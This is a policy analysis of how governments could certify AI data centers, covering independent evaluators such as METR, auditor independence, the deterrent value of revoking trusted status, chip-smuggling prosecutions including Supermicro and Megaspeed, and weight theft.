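An inspector who worked at a data center all year would see ordinary maintenance, not just what the operator prepares for visits. US regulators station examiners at the largest banks for similar reasons. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, cited this precedent in September 2026 when he committed the company to giving outside evaluators "employee-like access".

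Anthropic announced the first such arrangement on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six employees also got company equipment and a workspace. METR will publish its results, but Anthropic can require it to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially. The arrangement is an example of deep access, but METR is assessing the risks of Anthropic's models, not how well Anthropic protects its weights.

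METR's earlier work shows that such access can reveal a difference between a company's public and private claims that nobody without access could have noticed. In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the same document, where it called a factor above two plausible. METR read the private version, calculated a figure of 1.97 from one indicator, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Brinsa objects that the public got METR's conclusion without the evidence.

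Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, a month before Anthropic published the details, that METR was not a meaningful check because it had too few staff and Anthropic could take away any authority it had. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies". But it has also criticized Anthropic publicly. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the February 2026 report did not adequately support its own conclusion.

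Gyges is right about authority. A bank can't dismiss its examiners, because their powers come from the law. A company that can end its arrangement with evaluators has much the same power over them as a factory has over auditors it can replace, even if the company doesn't pay the evaluators.

Inspectors can grow too close to the people they inspect, even when they have legal powers. Short and colleagues review research suggesting that returning auditors concentrate on the problems they found before and may come to share the managers' point of view. Government inspectors who have long relationships with companies tend to give them the benefit of the doubt and impose milder penalties. A resident inspector sees the same managers every day, so the effect could be larger than the 4 percent effect Short and colleagues found for returning auditors.

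Rotating inspectors would help keep them independent, but a new inspector might need months to understand a large cluster. An agency could assign two resident inspectors to each data center for two-year terms and replace one every year, so that one always knew the site. Covering 40 data centers this way would take 80 people, while a program of long annual visits might need roughly 65.

### Auditing the auditors of data centers

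The evidence most strongly supports barring operators from choosing or directly paying their assessors. Each operator would instead pay a fixed fee into a government fund, and software would randomly assign an accredited assessor, excluding any firm that had recently advised the operator. The assessor would give its full report to the certifying agency. Details of security flaws would help thieves, so operators could ask for redactions, but only in the public version.

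A small program would need more frequent back-checks than Gujarat used. Suppose that five firms assess eight data centers each, and that one firm falsifies all its reports. If the agency rechecks 20 percent of sites, and each recheck exposes a false report half the time, the chance of catching that firm in a given year is:

1 − 0.9^8 ≈ 57 percent

Rechecking half the sites would raise the chance to about 90 percent.

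Rechecks are harder to interpret in security than in pollution control, because two honest security teams may find different flaws in the same network, while two honest teams measuring the same chimney can get similar numbers. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal that could solve this, in which whoever hires the auditor secretly changes something and checks whether the auditor reports it. At a data center, the agency and a few of the operator's staff could plant harmless faults, such as an active login for a former employee, around a dummy file. An assessor who reported only two of five faults would be careless, incompetent or captured by the operator, and the agency could stop assigning that firm work without proving which.

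Nobody has tried random assignment, central payment and planted faults together at AI data centers. There may be too few qualified firms for random assignment to make much difference. Foreign operators may refuse to admit an American assessor they did not choose. Every assessor with deep access is another insider who could steal the weights, so the agency would have to vet assessors as carefully as operators vet their own staff.

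Planted faults would at least give results quickly. If the agency planted five at each of 40 data centers, it would have 200 in the first year. It could let 20 operators hire and pay their own assessors, and assign assessors paid by the fund to the other 20. Both groups would use the same firms, as in the study by Duflo and colleagues. If the firms reported 60 of the 100 faults when operators paid them and 80 of the 100 when the fund did, chance would be unlikely to explain the difference.

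## Whether trusted status is withdrawn when it should be

An assessor's report of a serious fault achieves little unless the certifying agency acts on it. The agency's heaviest penalty is revoking trusted status, and operators will fear an honest report only if they expect the agency to use that penalty.

### When the threat of revocation deters cheating

The test of whether audits deter CTPAT members can be adapted to data center operators, with loss of status as the penalty. An operator will follow the rules if:

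chance of detection × chance of revocation × value of the status > gain from cheating

The second term is the chance that officials revoke the status once they have caught the operator. Suppose a certified operator could rent 2,000 H100 chips to a barred company at $3 an hour each, when lawful customers pay $2. Its gain over a year would be:

2,000 chips × 8,760 hours × $1 ≈ $17.5 million

Suppose too that easier access to chips adds $40 million a year to the operator's profits for the next ten years. Ignoring interest, the status is worth $400 million. If officials have a 20 percent chance of detecting the deal, and revoke the status in half the cases they detect, the expected loss is:

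0.2 × 0.5 × $400 million = $40 million

The operator should turn the customer away. If officials revoked trusted status in only 10 percent of cases, the expected loss would be $8 million and cheating would pay. Cheating breaks even when officials revoke in about 22 percent of cases.

Fines and prosecutions would add to the expected loss. But the condition only covers decisions by people who care about the company's status. An administrator who takes a bribe to copy a model's weights loses a job and perhaps goes to prison, but the $400 million loss falls on the company.

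### What CBP does about its members

CBP may suspend or remove a CTPAT member whose security falls short, but it is not legally required to. Officials told GAO that they try to fix problems with the company first and decide case by case. In its January 2026 audit, GAO found that CBP had no clear written criteria for these decisions. GAO also read the files of five randomly chosen members that had been involved in incidents. For eight incidents, staff had noted that they would not investigate, without further explanation.

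One of the five was an airline involved in a September 2021 incident in which CBP seized prescription medication. CBP decided not to analyze the incident and did not change the airline's status. The airline was involved in 37 more incidents before CBP suspended it in October 2023. CBP reinstated it in April 2024, and another incident occurred the same day. By the end of September, the airline had been involved in 76 incidents since its reinstatement, and GAO found no sign that CBP had taken further action.

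The airline's conduct may not have got worse, since CBP had begun logging smaller violations at about that time. CBP may have been right to leave the airline in the program, but staff did not write down their reasons, so GAO could not tell whether they had judged the case well or neglected it.

A simple limit on the number of incidents would not have solved the problem, because it would mostly punish companies that move a lot of other people's cargo. In GAO's figures, the 31 air carriers involved in incidents averaged about 29 each over five years, while the 49 importers averaged little more than one. A limit would be unfair to a cloud company with thousands of customers for the same reason, so written criteria for data centers should depend on what the operator knew, what it should have checked and how it responded.

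Trade summaries such as the one by CT Strategies report that CBP suspended or removed 166 of the 480 members involved in incidents, or 35 percent. That number appears in GAO's text, but GAO judged the enforcement data "not sufficiently reliable" for its purposes. GAO describes the 166 as members in one passage and as records in another. CBP seemed to have recorded the same suspension more than once in 30 instances. If each instance contains one surplus record, 136 remain, or 28 percent of the 480. A record was missing in seven other cases, and 99 of the 166 records were incomplete.

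Even an accurate percentage would be a poor estimate of the chance of revocation in the deterrence condition. It counts temporary suspensions along with removals, and treats the airline's case as an enforcement success although CBP acted only after 38 incidents. The Department of Homeland Security, CBP's parent, accepted GAO's recommendation to write decision criteria, with a target date of February 27, 2026. The Commission's data on Europe's AEO program are patchy, so they are unlikely to yield a better estimate.

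### The first trusted companies in China

Officials can't revoke trusted status for misconduct they have no way of detecting, and the VEU program had this problem from the start. The Commerce Department approved the first five Chinese companies in October 2007 without visiting them, because officials already knew them from years of license applications. It planned to rely on later on-site reviews, which it called critical to the program.

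That same month, China's Ministry of Commerce barred Chinese organizations from hosting foreign officials for export-control investigations without its permission. GAO's *Export Controls* (2008) reported that, almost a year later, the two governments still had no agreement specific to the program. The US Commerce Department had asked to conduct one review under a 2004 agreement on inspections, but the two sides had postponed it. The department had not finished its procedures for choosing which companies to review, and its export control officer in Beijing did not know how a review would work.

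GAO recommended suspending the program in China until both gaps were closed. Commerce disagreed, arguing that the 2004 agreement covered all export-control inspections and that its general procedures for checking shipments would be enough. GAO replied that the 2004 agreement required extra Chinese government paperwork that the program was supposed to spare companies, and that a check on one shipment is narrower than a review of a whole company.

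The two governments reached a new agreement in January 2009, about 19 months after BIS created the program. Reviews then began, and GAO marked its recommendations as implemented. The agreement is classified, so outsiders can't judge how freely American inspectors could choose what to see.

Little equipment was at risk in the meantime. By June 2008, only one of the three companies approved for chipmaking equipment had received any under the program, and about 94 percent of such exports to China still went under licenses. It is also unclear whether licensed buyers faced closer inspection. Between fiscal years 2002 and 2007, Commerce required a check after delivery as a condition of 903 of 1,466 licenses for chipmaking equipment and materials, but it would not let GAO publish how many checks it had made.

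A host government could protect a certified data center from losing its trusted status by keeping inspectors waiting. The certifying agency could guard against this by making the status lapse automatically if no inspection takes place within, say, 60 days of a request. Deliveries would then stop without officials having to prove misconduct or accuse the host government of anything.

### Status lost without misconduct

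The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748* lets the End-User Review Committee remove validated end-user (VEU) status by majority vote, which makes the status formally easier to lose than to get. But it sets no deadline for removals equivalent to the 30 days the committee has to decide on a complete application. A department that disagrees with the outcome can also take the dispute to a higher committee.

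The best-known withdrawals of trusted status had little to do with conduct. When the Bureau of Industry and Security withdrew the status of Samsung, SK hynix and Intel plants in China in 2025, it did not accuse any of them of misusing equipment. It gave no reason in the rule, but said in a press release, *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025), that foreign-owned plants had a privilege that no American-owned plant in China had. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC lost the status for its Nanjing plant on the same date, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Revokes VEU Authorizations for Foreign-Owned Chip Factories in China*.

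The Intel entry was already out of date, because Intel had completed the sale of its Dalian plant to SK hynix earlier that year (The Standard, *US makes it harder for SK Hynix Samsung to make chips*).

In an earlier case, in December 2024, BIS removed three other companies from the program in the same rule that added 140 organizations to the Entity List, its main export blacklist (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List*, 2024). This case is harder to classify because the rule was part of a broad tightening of controls on China's chip industry, and the timing alone is not evidence that the three companies had broken their conditions.

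The companies that lost their status in 2025 got 120 days to apply for licenses. BIS said it intended to let them keep running their existing plants but not expand or upgrade them, and it expected 1,000 more license applications a year. But on December 30, 2025, Reuters reported that Washington had given Samsung and SK hynix annual licenses for 2026 (The Star's *US approves Samsung, SK Hynix chipmaking tool shipments to China for 2026* (2025)). TSMC also got an annual license, which it said let it receive controlled goods "without the need for individual vendor licenses" (Cao's *US Grants TSMC License for Chipmaking Tool Exports to China* (2025)).

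An annual license of that kind is much like a trusted status with an expiry date. It makes enforcement easier, because officials who lose confidence in a company can decline to renew its license without having to assemble a majority against it. But the company can plan only a year ahead, and a data center takes longer than that to build and pay for.

Withdrawing status for policy reasons also weakens the deterrent against misconduct. Suppose the operator in the example faces a 25 percent chance each year of losing its status however well it behaves. It would then expect to keep the status for a little under four of the ten years, and the status would be worth about $150 million instead of $400 million. With the same chances of detection and revocation, the expected loss from cheating falls to $15 million, which is less than the $17.5 million gain from serving the barred customer. A government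 could limit this damage by promising long notice or compensation whenever it withdraws status for reasons other than misconduct.

### Why a large operator is hard to punish

SK hynix's dealings with Washington since losing its trusted status show that a large company can have leverage against withdrawal. In October 2026, Reuters' sources said that Samsung and SK hynix were upgrading their Chinese plants to make more advanced memory chips, according to the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ's *Samsung и SK Hynix модернизируют свои китайские заводы по выпуску продвинутых чипов* (2026). Samsung said it was working closely with Washington. BIS had said 14 months earlier that it did not intend to license upgrades, so it may have softened its position.

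A larger dispute came to light the next month. SK hynix was considering a $45 billion investment in New York and planned to pay for part of it by increasing production at Dalian with American equipment. The Commerce Department was reluctant to approve the equipment because it might be used to expand or upgrade the plant (Lee 2026, *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea*). A tax incentive for the New York project had a year-end deadline (Wang 2026, *US chip curbs on China complicate SK Hynix's US$45 billion NAND plan*).

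Commerce had held out for a time, so being large does not guarantee that a company gets what it wants. But officials who enforced their published policy now risked losing a factory at home. A data center operator that had promised to invest in American AI would have similar leverage over an agency considering whether to revoke its certificate.

An operator's customers also give it leverage against withdrawal. Suppose customers are using 80,000 of its 100,000 chips, and it has four competitors of the same size, each with 10 percent of its chips free. If the operator had to stop serving its customers, the competitors together could take on only 40,000 chips' worth of work, leaving half of it without a provider. Some of the customers left without service might be hospitals, banks or government ministries. Such dependence already helped Microsoft's GCC High win FedRAMP approval, and shutting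 down a service in use would be harder than refusing to approve one.

Revocation would end the operator's easy access to new chips and return it to ordinary licensing, while the data center kept running on the chips it already had. Customers would be spared, but the threat of revocation would weaken as the operator bought more of the chips it wanted. If the operator in the example has already bought most of them, and the status is worth only another $100 million, the expected loss from cheating is $10 million. An operator that had good reason to comply when it was certified would now profit from breaking the rules, just when it has the most computing power to divert.

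Chips go out of date, which restores some of the leverage. An operator that replaces 100,000 chips every five years needs 20,000 new ones a year to stay the same size. Getting new chips matters a great deal to a company competing to train frontier models, but much less to one content to rent out old chips until they fail.

### Penalties that officials would be willing to use

If revocation is too drastic to use, an agency needs lesser penalties. In the example, officials who revoke a $400 million status in a tenth of cases create an expected loss of $8 million. Suppose they could instead impose a penalty of $100 million, and did so in nine cases out of ten:

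0.2 × 0.9 × $100 million = $18 million

A penalty a quarter of the size would deter more than twice as well, and just enough to make this deal a bad one.

BIS already has some of the necessary powers. Its committee can remove particular goods from a company's authorization by majority vote. The terms BIS announced for the Korean plants in 2025, which would let them operate but not expand, would also work as a penalty for misconduct. Supplement No. 10 would have allowed BIS to revoke an operator's status in just one country.

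A schedule for data centers might look like this:

| Finding | Penalty |
|---|---|
| A late report, or a fault the operator fixes quickly | More inspections, at the operator's expense |
| A serious fault left open past its deadline | No new chips until an inspector confirms the repair |
| Failure to check who owned a large customer that turned out to be barred | No new chips for a year, and loss of a cash deposit |
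| Knowing diversion, or hiding a theft | Revocation at every site |

The deposit would still give an operator something to lose once its data center is full. An operator that had put up $100 million when it was certified could forfeit that money even after its last chip arrived, and no customer would lose service as a result.

If penalties are graduated, officials may always choose the mildest one. CTPAT can already suspend a member instead of removing it, but the airline's six-month suspension apparently did little good. The agency could require a heavier penalty for each repeat violation within two years, and require officials to record the reason for any exception. GAO's auditors could then check those reasons, which they could not do in the airline's case.

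Some operators would break the rules and accept the smaller penalties as a business expense. If a violation has a 20 percent chance of being detected, the penalty must be at least five times the gain to deter it, even if the agency penalizes every violation it detects. The agency would therefore have to base penalties on what the operator earned from the violation, and a fixed scale of fines would soon be too low for the largest operators.

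### What revocation can't undo

Penalties that work against diversion work much less well against theft. A one-terabyte file of weights contains 8 trillion bits, so on a link that carries 10 gigabits per second it takes:

8,000,000,000,000 ÷ 10,000,000,000 = 800 seconds

Sending the file over this link takes about 13 minutes. BIS gave Samsung and SK hynix 120 days' notice, during which the same link could have sent the file almost 13,000 times. Even a revocation that took effect within an hour would come too late, because nobody can undo the copying.

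| What has gone astray | What revocation can still prevent |
|---|---|
| 1,000 of 10,000 chips that a smuggler hoped to divert | The loss of the other 9,000 |
| A month of computing power rented to a barred company | Growth of the business, though the installed chips could go on serving it |
| One copy of a model's weights | Theft of later models, if their developers store them elsewhere |

Customs agencies can tolerate some failures because smugglers make repeated shipments. If CBP misses five shipments of drugs but expels the carrier before the sixth, the expulsion still does some good. The same reasoning applies fairly well to chips, which a smuggler needs by the thousand, but hardly at all to weights, which need to be stolen only once.

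Although CTPAT began as a defense against a single catastrophe, the incidents in CBP's records are mostly ordinary smuggling. Customs experience is therefore better evidence about enforcement against repeated, fairly small offenses than about preventing a single catastrophic failure, which weight theft resembles.

Stolen weights lose value as better models appear. Open-weight models have been catching up with closed ones on hacking tasks within months, so a thief's advantage there might last less than a year. That is long enough to do serious damage with a model that can break into well-defended networks.

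The deterrence condition is also harder to satisfy for theft. Suppose a foreign intelligence service offered the owner of a certified operator $100 million for a copy of a frontier model, and the chance of detection was 5 percent. If revocation were certain to follow detection, the expected loss would be:

0.05 × 1 × $400 million = $20 million

The threat of revocation can deter an operator only to a limited extent, because the operator can't lose more than the status is worth. Prison sentences might deter the owner, if the owner lives somewhere that would impose them.

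Developers can act faster than governments. A developer that releases decryption keys only to approved machines can stop releasing them as soon as something looks wrong, and order the operator to delete its copies of the weights. A false alarm would make some computing capacity unavailable for a few days, but the developer would still have the original weights. It therefore makes sense to withdraw weights from an operator on suspicion alone, even though cutting off its chips should require evidence. The certifying agency could make a clause allowing such suspensions a condition of certification, which would let it demand a suspension if the developer hesitated.

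Most operators that lose weights will be victims, but an operator that expects to lose a status worth $400 million for reporting a theft has a strong reason to keep quiet, and officials may have no other way of finding out. The developer would then keep sending new models to a data center that a thief had already entered. An agency could let an operator keep its status if it had met the security standard and reported the theft within, say, 24 hours. The agency would still move the weights elsewhere until inspectors found how the thief got in.

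## Whether certification would stop diversion

Officials looking for diversion can't rely on the operator's own account, because the operator may be involved. They need evidence the operator doesn't control, such as a supplier's delivery records. A smuggler can redirect chips before they reach the data center that ordered them, or remove them after an inspector has counted them. The chips can also stay in place while a barred customer rents them.

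### How many chips reach China

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, gives the most thorough public estimate of smuggling. Epoch estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had moved computing power equal to about 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China, roughly a third of the country's total. The 90 percent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch used two methods. It first added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists said had gone missing, about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered that number to allow for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of about 530,000. Separately, it multiplied the number of dealers selling banned chips in China by how many each probably sold in a year, which gave a median of about 700,000.

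The first result depends heavily on how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch assumes that investigators and reporters find about a quarter of it, partly because that is roughly the detection rate for tax evasion, but it can't rule out 10 percent or 80 percent. Two cases also make up about 89 percent of the documented chips. One involves staff of the American server maker Supermicro, and the other involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company.

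The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch's estimate for that year is similar, but it is weak confirmation because Epoch based much of its dealer calculation on the CNAS model.

Customs records provide a more independent clue about diversion. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. At $30,000 a chip, the $3.2 billion gap is equivalent to roughly 100,000 chips. Some of the gap may come from differences in how the two countries classify goods.

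### Who diverts them

In the largest prosecution, which began in March 2026, the US government accuses Supermicro staff of selling $2.5 billion of servers to a front company that passed most of them to Chinese buyers through brokers. Prosecutors say $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025.

Smaller cases also involve middlemen. Alan Hao Hsu of Texas and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling in October 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. They and others had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips in about eight months. Two other men charged in the scheme pleaded not guilty, The Wire China reports. In a Florida case, prosecutors say two people set up a fake real estate company in Tampa as a front for shipping Nvidia chips to China (Fortune, 2026). In October 2026, the FBI arrested the owner of a California technology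 company, whom prosecutors accuse of using false paperwork to send more than $300 million of servers through third countries (U.S. Department of Justice, *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*, 2026).

The profits from diversion are large compared with some of the punishments. Epoch lists one set of chips that cost about $50 million and resold for $103 million. In June 2026, a California court sentenced one person to a year and a day in prison for conspiring to export AI chips (Clough 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*).

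Most of these defendants are sellers and middlemen, who would have had no reason to apply for a data center certificate. Megaspeed accounts for about 39 percent of Epoch's documented total, and nearly all the rest allegedly passed through Supermicro's staff, resellers and front companies. Certification could still hinder them if suppliers could ship large orders only to certified sites or under a license. A fake real estate company would then have to obtain a license or find a certified operator willing to take delivery.

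### Chips that never reach the site

Prosecutors say the front company in the Supermicro case "did not have the capacity to store or use" the servers it was buying. An operator seeking certification would have trouble hiding such a shortfall, because officials would examine its building and power supply before approving it. An operator that bought 50,000 chips would need 75 megawatts to run them, assuming 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling. If it had only a 20-megawatt connection, it could run about 13,000 of them and would have to explain where the rest were.

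In May 2025, according to Morgan Lewis, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told exporters to be suspicious if a data center could not confirm that it had enough power, cooling and space for the chips it had ordered. But an exporter usually depends on the customer's answer, while a certifying agency could inspect the site.

Officials could also compare suppliers' shipping records with the operator's inventory. The inventories in Supplement No. 10 would have been due only twice a year, in February and August. The servers that allegedly reached China in April and May 2025 would have moved between those reports, and they were worth about as much as 17,000 chips at $30,000 each. Software could compare the shipping and inventory records every month at little cost.

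### Chips that leave after delivery

Chips counted in an inspection in February may be gone by May. According to The Standard's *US indicts Megaspeed intermediary in Chinese Nvidia chip scam*, prosecutors allege that the conspirators in the Supermicro case used dummy servers to pass US inspections after shipping the real ones to China. An inspector who only counted servers would not have detected the alleged substitution.

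To catch this, an inspector could pick servers at random, switch them on and have the chips identify themselves. A small sample is enough if many servers are fake. If 10 percent are, the chance of testing 44 servers and finding no fakes is:

0.9^44 ≈ 1 percent

If only 1 percent of the 6,250 servers that hold 50,000 chips are fake, an inspector would have to test about 450 servers at random to have about a 99 percent chance of finding a fake one. Sampling is therefore much less likely to catch an operator that removes a few chips at a time than one that empties a whole data hall.

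An operator can also remove chips without leaving fakes behind. If it has 100,000 chips and 5 percent fail each year, it has a legitimate reason to get rid of 5,000 a year. It could sell some working chips to a smuggler and record them as broken. To catch this, inspectors would have to see the failed chips or get the manufacturer to confirm it had received them.

### Who would make the visits

BIS has few people for this work. In the mid-2020s it had roughly a dozen export control officers stationed abroad and completed about 1,000 to 1,500 end-use checks a year, covering all kinds of controlled goods. Its capacity may have grown since. Visiting each of Malaysia's 117 approved data center projects once a year would take about a tenth of those checks, and testing hundreds of servers takes much longer than an ordinary visit.

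The host government also has to cooperate. Singaporean officers joined BIS agents on a check in June 2025, so Prime Minister Lawrence Wong's offer to facilitate US checks has a precedent. AsiaOne reports that Wong also promised to ensure that businesses in Singapore comply with other countries' export controls, which is hard to reconcile with his position that Singapore does not enforce those controls. Which of these Singapore acted on would matter if an inspector found chips missing and wanted the police to search a warehouse.

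Malaysia has offered to help but wants evidence before it acts. In March 2025, its trade minister said the United States had asked it to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, and that he had formed a task force to tighten the rules, according to Fortune (2025). In November 2026, his successor, Johari Abdul Ghani, said Malaysia had received no evidence of illegal re-exports by data center tenants. He wanted names and shipping manifests before acting, saying "We cannot simply accuse," according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. That condition is fair, but US officials may be unable to meet it if their suspicion comes from secret intelligence.

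### Chips that stay while a barred customer rents them

The BIS opinions of 2009 and 2014 left cloud computing outside the export rules because of how those rules define an export. Export controls apply when goods, software or technology pass to another country or person, but a customer who rents computing only sends data and receives results, while the chip stays where it is. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* explains that BIS treated software similarly, so a foreign customer could use a program on an American server without an export taking place, provided the customer couldn't download the program or receive its code.

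BIS warned in May 2025 that a license might be necessary if the customer was training AI models for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. It also told exporters to be wary of any cloud company that could not confirm that its users were headquartered outside China. But such a warning sign only obliges an exporter to ask more questions, and renting computing power to an ordinary Chinese business remained lawful.

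An assessor could therefore have found no missing chips and no violations at a data center that worked mainly for Chinese AI companies. To prevent this, BIS would have had to make the operator promise not to serve them, as it considered doing for Data Center VEUs in 2024. The November 2026 rule now requires a license for large rentals, so an assessor could check compliance with the law instead of with a special promise.

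ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's computing power at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. Most of it comes from domestic companies and chips that Chinese customers use remotely. Epoch's smuggling estimate excludes remote use.

Operators' own customer checks should catch a Chinese company that rents 2,000 chips under its own name, but they work less well if the company divides the job among many subsidiaries and operators. Members of a working group at the Institute for Security and Technology noted that if a customer could split a sensitive job across ten clusters, the monitoring threshold might have to be ten times lower. That would reduce the November rule's threshold from about 760 H100s to about 76, or roughly ten servers. Many universities and startups rent that much, and they would face identity checks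 and closer logging because a few other customers might split jobs to avoid detection.

Certification could help an agency detect a company that splits its chip rentals among several operators. If ten certified operators each report a customer renting 700 chips, and all ten customers have the same parent company, the agency that receives the reports can add up the rentals, which no operator could do alone. The agency would still have to discover the common parent, and it would miss rentals from uncertified operators.

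### Megaspeed

The Megaspeed case involves all these methods. Some of the facts are not seriously disputed. According to the U.S. *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026), the Commerce Department began investigating the company in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June 2025, Nvidia put Megaspeed on a list of companies it would not sell to. BIS agents and Singaporean officers visited Megaspeed that month and interviewed its chief executive, and the Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. Malaysia is investigating Megaspeed's local unit.

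The smuggling accusation remains unproven. On December 8, 2026, the Justice Department unsealed a charge against Shuwei Shao. CBS News' *Executive who worked with Megaspeed charged with diverting Nvidia tech to China* describes Shao as the head of a Chinese electronics company that works with Megaspeed. Prosecutors allege that Shao conspired with two defendants in the Supermicro case to divert servers to China, partly for Megaspeed and its customers (U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026)). Megaspeed is not one of the three defendants and had earlier denied evading export controls.

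The new charge also affects Epoch's estimate. In April, Epoch counted the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases separately because Megaspeed and the front company appeared to be different businesses. If Supermicro staff also diverted servers for Megaspeed, Epoch may have counted some chips twice.

Other evidence concerns the matters that a certifying agency would examine:

- **Chips.** Epoch cites press reports that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia found equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at its sites. The other 50,000 may have gone to China, or may have been in storage or at sites that Nvidia did not visit. Epoch's range for how many were diverted starts at zero.
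- **Ownership.** C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found a web of ultimate owners who "may have ties" to China.
- **Customers.** Nanos, Nishball and Patel, in *MegaSpeed*, name the Chinese technology company Alibaba as the primary customer. They track Megaspeed's data centers in Malaysia but could not get access to its cloud service.

Certification would probably have exposed the missing chips. Officials would have asked about a gap of 50,000 chips after the first inventory, and Megaspeed would have had to produce them or lose its status. It is less certain that certification would have revealed who owned Megaspeed. C4ADS found only possible ties, working partly from corporate data that BIS could also have examined. But the committee that grants VEU status could have refused Megaspeed on that doubt alone.

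If Alibaba was the main customer, the operator would have listed it in an honest application. Officials would then have had to decide whether to approve the operator knowing about this business, which was generally lawful.

But Megaspeed had little reason to apply for certification. Until November 2026, a Singaporean company could generally buy advanced chips for use in Singapore or Malaysia without a US license, so it would have gained nothing from a certificate that waived licenses. A company with something to hide would have kept buying chips without a certificate. Now that both countries are subject to a license requirement, such a company would have to apply for a license, seek a certificate or move its business elsewhere.

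### Checks by the seller

Nvidia can check buyers who would never apply for a certificate. It has a commercial reason to know where its chips are, and its count of Megaspeed's equipment provided some of the best evidence in the case. By December 1, 2026, Nvidia had announced three senior posts reporting to its chief executive: a chief compliance officer, a chief security officer and a vice president for intelligence and national security. It had also just said it would require foreign cloud companies to use its location tool. Neither step has had time to produce results.

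Nvidia's earlier record gives reason for caution. Tom's Hardware reported that the company used to say there was "no evidence of chip diversion". One of Epoch's smuggling cases is a $120 million order so large that Nvidia sent staff to inspect the site. They were there to check that the equipment was properly installed, not whether the buyer was allowed to have it.

A seller that refuses an order loses the revenue. Outlook India's *Did Nvidia's Intervention Affect A US Investigation Into Suspected China Chip Diversion?* (2026) reports that Democrats in Congress are examining whether Nvidia's contacts with Commerce officials influenced the Megaspeed investigation. They have not established that the contacts did. A certifying agency could avoid relying on Nvidia's judgment by requiring the company to hand over serial numbers, delivery addresses and location readings, and drawing its own conclusions.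 The agency would need the same data from server makers, because they handle many of the sales.

### Whether diversion would move elsewhere

If certified data centers become hard to use, smugglers and barred customers may go to uncertified ones. Tom's Hardware reports that one Chinese AI company has already made a similar move. It was training a model at a Malaysian data center, which it rented through a Singaporean subsidiary. When Singapore tightened its controls, the data center asked it to register a company in Malaysia instead, so only the name on the contract changed.

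Barred users can also switch between renting chips and buying smuggled ones. The Institute for Security and Technology expects that tighter limits on cloud access could increase demand for smuggled hardware, while more legal chip sales to China could reduce demand for rented chips. Smugglers also have routes outside the five countries in the November rule. C4ADS identified 50 shipments of restricted chips, worth about $13.4 million, that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025.

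Smugglers would probably not shift all of their diversion to uncertified sites, because each change costs them money and the supply of chips outside certified sites is limited. Suppose a region buys 1 million chips a year and smugglers take 150,000 of them, or 15 percent. If certified operators buy 800,000 and keep them all, smugglers would need 75 percent of the remaining 200,000 to get the same number. Officials would notice losses on that scale much more easily, particularly if they had moved inspectors from certified sites to the others. If certified operators bought only 100,000 chips, smugglers would need about 17 percent of the rest, and certification would do little to reduce diversion.

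Inspecting only certified data centers can't show whether diversion has fallen or moved, since they would look equally clean in both cases. Officials would need to measure what happens elsewhere:

| What to measure | If total diversion fell | If diversion moved |
|---|---|---|
| Missing chips at uncertified sites | No increase | Increase |
| Banned chips for sale in China | Fewer | About as many, traced to uncertified buyers |
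| Markup on banned chips in China | Rises | Changes little |
| Gaps between Chinese import records and neighbors' export records | Shrink overall | Shrink for one country, grow for another |
| Large rentals to Chinese-owned customers | Fall at all operators | Fall at certified operators, rise at others |

Some of these measures could be misleading. Legal sales of H200 chips to China may lower the markup on smuggled ones, so officials should track the price of chips that are still banned. Total shipments to a country are even harder to interpret. Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, more than four times the figure a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware. Malaysia was building many data centers at the time, so the increase could have come from legitimate business, smuggling or both.

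Serial numbers would provide the clearest evidence about the diversion of physical chips. Investigators could buy banned chips in China, or get photographs of their labels, and ask the manufacturers who first received them. If certified operators had bought 60 percent of the region's chips but had first received only 5 of 100 traced chips, their chips would be diverted much less often than other buyers' chips. But if dealers were still selling as many chips as before, the smugglers would have switched to other suppliers.

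Rented chips never appear on that market. To find out whether rentals had moved, BIS would have to collect customer reports from every large operator, certified or not, and trace a random sample of customers to their ultimate owners.
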